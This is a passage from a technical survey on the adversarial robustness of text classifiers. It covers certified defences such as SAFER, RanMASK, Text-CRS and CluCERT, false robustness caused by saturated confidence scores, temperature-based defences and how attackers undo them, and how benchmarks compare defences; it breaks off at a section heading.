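Suppose the overlaps are 0.95 for "moving", 0.90 for "funny" and 0.98 for "film". Their product is 0.838, so Δ = 0.162 and the gap must exceed 0.324. If the base classifier labels 4,500 of 5,000 copies positive, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share within 2.3 points of 90% with 99% confidence. The gap is then at least 0.877 − 0.123 = 0.754, which certifies all 27 variants of the phrase. The base classifier may still mislabel "a stirring and amusing film" when given that text alone.

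Long texts need almost complete overlap to be certified. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, Δ is 0.63, so certification would require a gap above 1.27, which is impossible. SAFER can certify long reviews because many words belong to small groups linked by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, all its members share the same set and the overlap is exactly 1. Larger sets make complete overlap more common but also damage the copies more, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDB show.

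| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With BERT as the base classifier, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, a network far too deep for useful interval bounds.

RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same idea to search ranking, gives the intuition: if the copies hide most of the words and the attacker has changed only a few, a copy is unlikely to show all the changed words together. A copy that shows none of them is the same as a copy of the original. For a text of n words, of which each copy keeps s and the attacker changes at most d,

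Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n.

For an AG News item of 44 words and copies that keep only four of them, one changed word gives Δ = 0.09, three give 0.25, five give 0.39 and six give 0.46. If the correct class has at least 90% of the copies and no other class has more than 8%, the gap is 0.82 and the certificate covers any five changes. The copies have to hide so many words because, if they kept half the words, a single change would appear in half the copies and Δ would be 0.5.

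This guarantee holds for any replacement words, so it needs no synonym list, but it limits how many words the attacker can change. SAFER's guarantee allows every word to change, provided each replacement is a listed synonym. *MaskPure* reports that on AG News, RanMASK's median certificate covered three changed words when it hid 80% of the text (92.0% accuracy) and five when it hid 90% (91.1% accuracy). By comparison, BERT-Attack changes about seven words in an average news item.

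In practice, researchers often use a looser condition. The correct class can lose only copies that show a changed word and that the base classifier currently labels correctly. Its loss is therefore at most βΔ, where β is the share of correct labels among the copies that show a changed word. Both RanMASK and *MaskPure* replace β with the overall share p_A. With two classes and p_A = 0.80, this raises the certificate for the 44-word item from three words to four. The fourth word is an estimate rather than a proven guarantee, because an attacker would choose the words that the classifier relies on, and copies that show those words may be labelled correctly more often than average.

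### Inserting, deleting and reordering words

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend smoothing to attacks that insert, delete or reorder words. They describe each attack as a change in the embeddings, a change in their order, or both, and choose random noise to match:

- For synonyms, the noise replaces words at random but favours close synonyms over distant ones.
- For reordering, it shuffles the words within groups.
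- For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds normally distributed noise to the embeddings.
- For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words.

Each type of noise has its own certified radius, the largest change that provably does not alter the label. For reordering, the radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ sets how far the shuffling can move a word, and the attacker's change is the total number of positions the words move. With λ = 20, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 16. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one position, so the certificate covers eight such swaps. For synonyms, the method ranks each word's substitutes by similarity and adds up the ranks of those used. A radius of 16 would allow 16 words to change to their closest synonyms, or one word to change to its sixteenth-closest.

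Zhang and colleagues tested 500 texts per dataset at 99.9% confidence, with 100,000 random copies of each text. The table gives their results for BERT with the lowest noise. Every attack type has its own smoothed classifier.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean accuracy | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.68% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| IMDB | 91.52% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

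These certified figures are close to the clean accuracy, and some exceed it. This is probably because the definition sets no minimum radius, so a text seems to count even if its certificate covers only a very small change. When Zhang and colleagues required larger radii, certified accuracy declined and then dropped abruptly to zero. They also ran SAFER under the same conditions and got 92.0% on AG News and 86.4% on IMDB. The difference on AG News is four texts out of 500.

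### Limits on derivatives

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply a network's outputs can change. Their Growth Bound Matrix M has an entry M_ij for each output F_i and each input number x_j, and the derivative of F_i with respect to x_j never exceeds M_ij in size. If the attacker changes each x_j by δ_j, then

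|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

For example, if the entries are 3 and 5 and the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, the output can move by at most 1.1. Training adds the sum of the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes.

The inequality could support certificates, but Bouri and Saoud do not report how many texts it certifies. Their "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is an LSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and the same network scored only 76.8% under PWWS. They also computed the LSTM's matrix only for the last step in each reading direction, so it does not limit the effect of a word in the middle of the review.

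Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound on the output is the one above plus

½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where T_ijk limits the second derivatives. The original bound already holds by itself, so for the same M the extra term can only loosen it. Any benefit must come from the effect of the penalty on training.

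Bouri and colleagues' headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a ten-class set of Yahoo questions. This is again accuracy under the swarm attack, and it counts only texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it classified about 0.907 × 63.3 = 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The Growth Bound Matrix figure in the same table, 67.3%, apparently covers all texts. If so, the reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10. The same correction on IMDB lowers the convolutional network's result from 92.3% to 73%, compared with 84.3% for the older method.

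### Certificates for a language model

Smoothing requires only the labels that the model assigns to the copies, so it also works with a commercial language model whose parameters are secret. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5. They first had a language model shorten the text to its most important words, then made 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, mostly from WordNet, and grouped the copies by the similarity of their embeddings. Only labels from the largest group count toward the vote, which is meant to exclude copies whose meaning has drifted.

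The table gives the average number of changed words the certificates covered, on 2,000 texts per dataset at 95% confidence. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the hidden words. All the methods used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

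These radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof requires a worst-case value for the factor that multiplies Δ, but Wang and colleagues use p_A, assuming that the classifier's answer does not depend on whether a changed word is visible. The proof also assumes that two texts give identical copies whenever the changed words are hidden. This is true of RanMASK, which leaves a blank, but CluCERT replaces the hidden word with a synonym, so the attacker's choice can still affect the copy. The radius also applies to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text and might change which words the language model keeps.

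### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only words in the substitution sets. Ye and colleagues argue that, because SAFER has a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, its accuracy under TextFooler must be at least as high. That follows only if TextFooler is restricted to their synonyms, which have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler normally accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.5. Bouri and Saoud list an accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB of 9.5% for BERT with SAFER and 10.3% for undefended BERT. The test may have used SAFER with other settings, but this result is possible even if the certificate is valid.

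The sets can also contain words that do not belong. PWWS treated "terrible" as a synonym of "tremendous". If a classifier is certified to label "tremendous skill" as positive over a set that includes "terrible", it is guaranteed to label "terrible skill" as positive too. Such errors spread quickly when synonyms are chained together. Jia and colleagues considered giving all linked neighbours a single embedding, which would make any classifier robust immediately, but this would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

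With smoothing, the guarantee covers only the vote, so a developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time has no guarantee. Deploying the vote multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of copies, and a vote over a few copies can differ by chance from the vote over 100,000 copies used for certification. Voting also makes it harder for an attack to use the classifier's scores, which can raise measured robustness for reasons unrelated to the proof.

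### Why certified figures cannot be ranked across substitution sets

The percentages and radii above answer different questions.

| Method | Changes covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, convolutional network | Any number of words, up to eight neighbours each | 74.2% of IMDB |
| SAFER, BERT | Any number of words, synonyms with a cosine of at least 0.8 | 87.35% of IMDB |
| Text-CRS, BERT | Synonyms within a radius that varies by text | 89.6% of IMDB |
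| RanMASK, 90% hidden | Any replacement for a limited number of words | Median of five words on AG News |

A method can gain certified accuracy just because its synonym sets are smaller. The method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in the original experiment, but 79.74% when Ye and colleagues ran it with SAFER's synonyms. SAFER certified 81.16% with the same kind of network. Its lead is about seven points over the original result, but only 1.4 points when both methods use the same synonyms.

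If every substitution set in one experiment contains the corresponding set in another, a proof for the larger sets also covers the smaller ones. A classifier with 75% certified accuracy on the larger sets therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 75% on the smaller ones. A proof for the smaller sets does not cover the larger ones, and sets built from different word vectors or with different filters are rarely nested.

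## False robustness from uninformative confidence scores

If a defence only makes misclassified variants harder to find, it can raise accuracy under attack without raising robust accuracy. This is easy to do against score-based attacks because they depend on small changes in the classifier's probabilities. When those probabilities hardly change, an attack can fail on a text that has many misclassified variants.

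TextFooler uses the probability of the correct class to rank the words and to choose replacements that lower it. If that probability stays at 100% whichever word is removed, all the words tie and their order is arbitrary. If it also stays at 100% after any replacement that doesn't change the label, the attack discards that replacement, even if it would have changed the label in combination with others. The attack can then succeed only when a single replacement changes the label.

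### Votes and averages

The smoothing defences SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text. They can average the copies' logits, or count each copy's predicted label as a vote and report the vote shares as probabilities. If changing "funny" to "comical" lowers the positive logit's lead over the negative one from 2.5 to 0.9 in each of 100 copies, the averaged logits show the drop, but the vote stays at 100 to 0.

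Li and colleagues compared the two methods on AG News, using BERT and 100 copies of each text.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler, averaged logits | Under TextFooler, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting added 47 points when RanMASK hid 5% of the words and 10 points when it hid 90%. Copies missing 5% of their words are nearly identical, so they usually all get the same label, while copies missing 90% differ much more, and their vote shares still change when the attack replaces a word. With averaged logits, the 5% version scored only 2.4 points above undefended BERT, which is within sampling error.

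Some of the gain from voting could be real, because voting and averaging can assign different labels to the same text. All the attacks in this comparison rely on scores, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the gain is real. Li and colleagues say that comparing voting defences with others may be unfair, and they recommend averaging logits to demonstrate that a defence works.

### Changing the temperature

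A single classifier can hide its scores too. Its developer only has to divide the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a higher one makes them more equal. The highest logit stays the highest at any temperature, so no label changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of models that screen text for unsafe content, similarly notes that rescaling can neither create nor remove a change of label between paraphrases at a threshold of 50%.

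The next table applies three temperatures to the running example.

| Text | Lead of the positive logit | Positive, T = 1 | Positive, T = 0.01 | Positive, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a moving and funny film | 2.50 | 92% | 100% | 50.06% |
| a moving and comical film | 0.90 | 71% | 100% | 50.02% |
| a stirring and amusing film | −0.36 | 41% | 0% | 49.99% |

At T = 0.01, changing "funny" to "comical" lowers the probability from about 1 − 10^−109 to 1 − 10^−39. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot represent the difference, so both values round to exactly 1.

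In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes sentences and then lowered its temperature. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen label, rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. On AG News, accuracy under the same attack rose from 31.63% to 84.79%.

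The rescaled classifier gives every text the same label as the original classifier does, so any altered text that fools one also fools the other. Both therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 17.82% on Rotten Tomatoes. The figure of 54.35% is a valid but very loose upper bound. Under BAE, accuracy rose only from 31.39% to 37.71%, probably because many of BAE's replacements change the label on their own.

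Raina and colleagues also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each sentence before and after rescaling. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only two classes, changing the temperature should preserve the order exactly, so rounding is the likely cause of the low correlation. Rounding would also explain why TextFooler still reduced the accuracy of a classifier rescaled the other way, to an average confidence of 50.00007%, to only 20.98%. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, which leaves roughly a dozen distinguishable values between 50% and that average, enough to give an attack some guidance.

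*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces a similar failure in ballot-image classifiers to the limits of computer arithmetic. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, so the gradients that a white-box attack needed became zero. The networks looked robust until the researchers attacked them with a modified loss.

### Restoring the scores

An attacker can undo the rescaling by dividing the logits by their own temperature T_a. They run the attack on the outputs at T_a and then submit the finished texts to the original classifier. It misclassifies them too, because the labels are the same at both temperatures.

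Raina and colleagues describe two ways to choose T_a. The simpler is calibration, which aims to match the classifier's confidence to how often it is right. The attacker collects unaltered texts x_i with known labels y_i and chooses the temperature that minimises

−Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i; T).

For the overconfident classifier, calibration lowered average confidence to 90.36%, close to the clean accuracy of 88.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.82%.

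Calibration failed on the underconfident classifier. Average confidence stayed at about 50%, and accuracy under TextFooler was 21.89%, slightly higher than before calibration. Raina and colleagues suggest that the gradient-based search worked poorly because the right temperature lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

The alternative is to choose the temperature at which an attack lowers accuracy the most. Accuracy under attack is high at extreme temperatures and lowest in between, so a standard one-dimensional search can find the minimum in a few steps. Raina and colleagues ran this search with DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, and then used the resulting temperature for the other attacks. At that temperature, TextFooler reduced the underconfident classifier's accuracy to 17.82%.

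Each step of the search requires attacking a whole set of texts, so the search is much slower than calibration, which needs only ordinary texts. The search is also easier for the owner of a commercial service to detect.

An attacker who receives probabilities instead of logits can use the logarithms of the probabilities. These are the logits scaled by the defender's temperature, plus a constant. Softmax cancels the constant, and T_a can offset the temperature. This method fails if the probabilities are already exactly 1 and 0.

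More flexible calibration did not work as well. After Platt scaling, which can change the order of the logits, the overconfident classifier had an accuracy of 34.55% under TextFooler and the underconfident one had 70.33%.

### Overconfidence from normalised gradients

A developer can also make a classifier overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues first noticed this in DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training which they adapted from image classification. DDi-AT finds several harmful changes to a text's embeddings, combines their gradients, and normalises the combined gradient to the same length for every parameter update.

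This normalisation caused the overconfidence. DDi-AT's average confidence was 99.97% with it, and about 97% when Raina and colleagues removed it or shortened only unusually long gradients. A plausible reason is that gradients normally shrink as a network fits its training texts, but normalisation keeps the updates large, so training continues to push the logits apart.

They then added normalisation to other training methods. The table gives results for Rotten Tomatoes before and after calibration by the attacker.

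| Training | Average confidence | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| Ordinary, normalised | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| PGD | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% | 26.70% | 26.74% |
| PGD, normalised | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

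Calibration barely affects the networks trained without normalisation, so it does not make every classifier look weaker. PGD's modest gain under PWWS remains after calibration. With normalisation, calibration also lowers the accuracy of ASCC, which trains within the hull of a word's synonyms, from 54.32% to 15.13% under TextFooler. The 15.13% is less certain because all the calibrated figures for this network, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for ASCC without normalisation.

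False robustness can also reverse a ranking, which can lead a developer who tunes a method on uncalibrated results to choose the weaker classifier. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with either three or seven steps in its search for harmful changes. Under PWWS, the three-step version scored higher than the seven-step version before calibration (61.07% against 40.06%) but lower after it (23.08% against 31.21%).

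### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also looked for a way to use temperature that an attacker could not undo. They trained the network at a high temperature and then deployed it at T = 1. With two classes, giving the correct one a probability of 90% takes a logit lead of ln 9, or about 2.2, at T = 1, but about 439 at T = 200. Training at a high temperature therefore pushes the logits much further apart.

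The large logit differences make the deployed network overconfident, so its robustness needs testing after calibration. The next table compares training at T = 200 with training at T = 1, both with normalised gradients.

| Attack on Rotten Tomatoes | T = 1, calibrated | T = 200, uncalibrated | T = 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
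| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |

Under TextFooler, a gain of 8 points remains after calibration, with clean accuracy one point lower. The results are averages over three training runs, and the 26.83% has a standard deviation of 4.57 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Raina and colleagues suggest that an attack has to change the logits more when they are further apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 200 would also separate them without making any text harder to attack. The gap between the logits has to grow relative to the changes that word swaps cause.

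The method also failed on AG News, one of the six datasets Raina and colleagues tried. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training items, the same change raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Wang and Lin, who call the method TTSO in their benchmark, report much larger gains. Training BERT on SST-2 at T = 10 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 41.63%. They credit the method with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but they used the attack's default settings and describe no calibration before the attack. On Rotten Tomatoes, they report a gain from 3.94% to 35.27%. Raina and colleagues used the same network, dataset and training temperature, and measured a gain from 21.01% to 25.88% after calibration. The experiments differ in other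 ways, since the undefended accuracies also differ, but the gap between a 31-point gain and a 5-point gain suggests that much of TTSO's reported robustness comes from uninformative confidence scores.

Wang and Lin also propose TTSO++, which adjusts the temperature to the network's uncertainty:

T = 10 + 0.5 H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature always lies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ scored 43.27% on SST-2. Its lead over TTSO is within sampling error, as one would expect from such a small adjustment.

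*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) likewise reports "enormous robustness" from training at high temperatures. But the attacks were gradient-based, and saturated probabilities can make such attacks fail even when the predicted labels are no harder to change.

### Random noise

Scores can also mislead an attack by changing at random. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, designed a defence called AdvFooler that deliberately causes this by adding normally distributed noise to the input of every layer each time the classifier reads a text. The developer chooses the amount of noise so that clean accuracy drops by at most about one point. In one AG News item, the noise made "Yesterday" appear more important than "Airlines", which had been the most important word.

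With BERT on AG News, the defence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8% to 50.1% and the attack's average number of queries from 317 to 701. On IMDB, it raised accuracy from 11.9% to 49.1%. The defence needs no retraining and added 2.6% to the running time.

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each query several times and averaging the scores. In the running example, the probability of positive is 80% without "moving" and 88% without "film", so "moving" is the more important word. If the noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each reported probability, one query per deletion would put the two words in the wrong order about 29% of the time. Averaging 25 queries per deletion would reduce this to about 0.2%, but ranking the words of a 43-word news item would then take 1,075 queries instead of 43.

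Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would give an attacker roughly the original importance scores, and that they did not test this. They did run a hard-label attack, which left undefended BERT with 58.3% accuracy and AdvFooler with 78.8% to 85.7%, depending on the noise. They classified each finished text five times and used the most common label to decide whether it had fooled the defence.

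That result is weaker evidence than it appears. A hard-label attack moves its text back towards the original until it is only just misclassified, and noise can make it go too far. The repeated classification exposes this error only after the attack has ended, whereas an attacker who repeated the queries during the search could stop in time. The attack was also fairly weak to begin with. The published success rate implies a clean accuracy of 94.2%, which matches the AG News sample on which TextFooler had cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 36.8%.

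### Checks and their blind spots

Calibration is the check that takes the least effort, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every evaluation. Comparing the classifier's average confidence with its clean accuracy afterwards shows whether calibration worked, which it did not for the underconfident classifier. Calibration cannot restore lost information. If a defence reports a vote of 100 to 0, no temperature will show how close the copies came to changing their votes. Researchers with access to the whole system can avoid this problem by attacking the averaged logits and then testing the finished texts on the voting version. They can also replace the probability in the attack's search with the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, which does not saturate at 1.

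A hard-label attack does not use confidence scores, so if it makes the same random choices, its result will be identical at every temperature. If it succeeds much more often than TextFooler, the classifier's apparent robustness may be false. Hard-label attacks can be strong enough for this comparison. Against undefended BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, with a limit of 150 queries, Guo and colleagues found a success rate of 94.6% for hard-label attacks and 73.2% for TextFooler. But these attacks may change more words than the evaluation allows. At that query limit, the older attack by Maheshwary and colleagues changed 24.1% of the words on average, and LBA changed 12.1%. Under a strict cap on changed words, many of these successes would not count, and a classifier could pass the check only because the attack changed too many words.

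Texts that fooled another classifier can prove that the target has a weakness without using the target's confidence scores. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on the texts that TextFooler had made against the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 52.47%, lower than the 56.54% it kept when TextFooler attacked it directly. A direct attack should normally lower accuracy more than borrowed texts do, so this result suggests that the direct search failed. The borrowed texts still missed most of the problem, because accuracy under attack fell to 18.36% after calibration. Borrowed texts can also fail because two networks make different mistakes, as Si and colleagues found with retrained copies of BERT, so their failure is very weak evidence that the target is robust.

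For a random defence, the attacker should repeat queries during the search and test each finished text many times. Averaging removes random errors but not saturation, so attacking a defence that combines noise with voting requires both repeated queries and access to the underlying logits. The number of predictions per text also affects the measured accuracy. If a finished text receives the wrong label 40% of the time, a majority vote over five predictions will be correct about 68% of the time, but a service that classifies each text once will be correct only 60% of the time.

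## Comparing defences under the same attack conditions

Published figures for different defences usually come from different experiments, and the conditions can affect accuracy more than the defences do. Under TextFooler, the accuracy of undefended BERT on AG News was 12.5% in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, 14.7% in Dang and Ma's, 19.1% in Li and colleagues' and 36.8% in Hoang and colleagues'. A defence that scores 35% in one article could therefore be a large improvement or none at all. To rank defences, researchers have to attack all of them in the same way.

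### Four limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues set out to do this in 2021. They objected that earlier work had used different synonym sources, query limits and caps on changed words, and that most defences had faced only a few attacks. Their benchmark puts four limits on every attack:

- The altered text must have a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
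- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in an IMDB review.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

Li and colleagues chose the second and third limits by experiment. They ran five attacks on undefended BERT with increasing numbers of candidates per word, and settled on 50 because going above that barely lowered accuracy further. They chose the caps on changed words in a similar way. The limits therefore keep the attacks close to full strength. They also say that the limits ensure the quality of the altered texts, but they report no human ratings.

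At average text lengths, the query cap is 2,200 for AG News and 10,400 for IMDB. TextFooler used an average of 317 and 488 queries respectively against undefended BERT, so the cap rarely affects a greedy attack. Genetic and swarm searches did poorly under the cap in preliminary tests, and Li and colleagues left them out. They argue that allowing massive numbers of queries is unfair to defenders, because almost no classifier can withstand them. The cap is suitable for testing defences against an attacker who pays for each query, but not for estimating robust accuracy.

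The similarity limit of 0.84 comes from TextFooler's settings in the TextAttack library, where it is an angular similarity. But Li and colleagues describe it as a cosine, which would allow an angle of 33 degrees instead of 29. Either version is much stricter than the minimum cosine of 0.2 that the library normally uses for BERT-Attack. This may be why undefended BERT kept 27.2% accuracy on AG News under BERT-Attack in the benchmark, compared with 10.6% in the article that introduced the attack.

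The benchmark also bars defences from using the attacker's synonym lists, and requires those that classify many altered copies of a text to average the logits instead of taking a vote. Those defences use 100 copies for AG News and 16 for IMDB. The benchmark then runs TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset.

### A ranking that changes with the attack

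Li and colleagues compared eleven defences, all built on BERT. The table gives the results for eight of them under two of the attacks.

| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
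| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler and trails it by 7.7 points under BERT-Attack. Both gaps are well beyond sampling error. Among the eleven defences, FreeLB++ ranks first under TextFooler and seventh under BERT-Attack, where second to seventh place are only about three points apart. Li and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy on clean and altered texts from both datasets.

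Each defence's worst result is the relevant one for a defender who cannot choose the attack. On AG News this is 41.8% for FreeLB++, 38.6% for training on attacked texts and 37.9% for RanMASK. FreeLB++ still comes first, but its lead falls from about 13 points to 3, and a 3-point lead is within the sampling error for separate samples. Combined accuracy over all three attacks could be lower for each defence and change the order again.

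The ranking of defences also depends on the dataset. SAFER ranks in the middle on AG News but second on IMDB under all three attacks. On IMDB, FreeLB++ leads SAFER by 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues call this a large margin under every attack, but only the lead under TextFooler is clearly larger than sampling error.

The ranking partly reflects how much each defence was tuned. Li and colleagues chose the number of steps for their own method, FreeLB++, separately for each dataset, but took the other defences' settings from the original articles. PGD scored 24.8% under TextFooler in this comparison, the lowest of the eleven. In their separate test of how far PGD may move the embeddings, a limit of 0.1 gave 43.6%, which would have put it second.

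### Access to the attacker's synonyms

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all need a list of synonyms during training. In the main comparison, the attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender took them from ordinary GloVe vectors. Li and colleagues then repeated the AG News test with the defender using the attacker's list.

| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
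|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

A shared list adds 7 to 16 points. Under TextFooler, it moves SAFER and DNE from below plain training to well above it on attacked texts. Under TextBugger, it brings SAFER about level with FreeLB++ (55.4% against 55.9%). Comparisons with SAFER could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same rival method, depending on whether SAFER was tested with a shared list or separate lists.

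Li and colleagues recommend separate synonym lists for attacker and defender because a defender cannot dictate which words an attacker uses. But about 70% of the words in their defender's list also occurred in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. They do not report how much of the attacker's list the defender's list contained, which would be more informative because a defence depends on how many of the attacker's words it has trained on.

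The GloVe list was probably worse as well as different, since lists built from ordinary vectors contain more antonyms. These errors may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Testing the defences with a good list from another source, such as WordNet, would separate the effect of list quality from the effect of using a different list.

The rule is stricter for some methods than for others. To train on attacked texts, the defender needs the attack itself, which provides more information than a synonym list would. Li and colleagues point this out but still rank the method alongside the others.

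### Full test sets and default settings

Wang and Lin built their 2025 benchmark because the older one covered only two datasets and no defence from after 2021. They tested eight defences, none of which needs a synonym list or a particular type of network. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT train on altered embeddings, while Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling far below a set level. The others are label smoothing, an adversarial variant of it, and TTSO and TTSO++, which both train at a high temperature.

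Wang and Lin attacked every text in each test set (1,821 sentences for SST-2) because a small subset may not be representative. They used TextAttack's default settings for TextFooler and TextBugger, so TextFooler had no limit on how many words it could change. The table gives their SST-2 results.

| Defence | BERT, clean | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, TextBugger | RoBERTa, TextFooler | DeBERTa, TextFooler |
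|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 7.80% | 8.57% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 8.79% | 8.73% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 6.43% | 10.32% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 9.23% | 11.04% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 5.44% | 7.36% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 11.64% | 22.24% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 23.50% | 15.76% |
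| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 45.63% | 55.02% |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 48.93% | 56.07% |

The high-temperature methods score highest in every comparison, leading by 22 to 34 points under TextFooler. Wang and Lin found a similar pattern with BGE-M3, a newer and larger network. TTSO++ scored 47.61% and TTSO 45.96%, while the best of the remaining defences scored 12.96%.

Below the top two defences, the ranking depends on the network. Adversarial label smoothing beats standard label smoothing by 12 points on RoBERTa but trails it by 6 points on DeBERTa. Flooding-X helps BERT slightly but makes RoBERTa more vulnerable. Li and colleagues compared defences only on BERT, so their results cannot show such reversals.

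Wang and Lin's benchmark leaves out FreeLB++ and RanMASK, the two defences that had done best on AG News in the older benchmark. Both meet Wang and Lin's conditions, since neither needs synonyms or a particular network. Their version of FreeLB differs greatly from FreeLB++. It takes five steps of length 0.03 from a starting change of about 0.05, so the change to the embeddings can hardly exceed 0.2, while FreeLB++ took 30 steps on AG News. Wang and Lin also tried five strengths of label smoothing but kept the default settings for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. Their results are therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

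### The same defences after calibration

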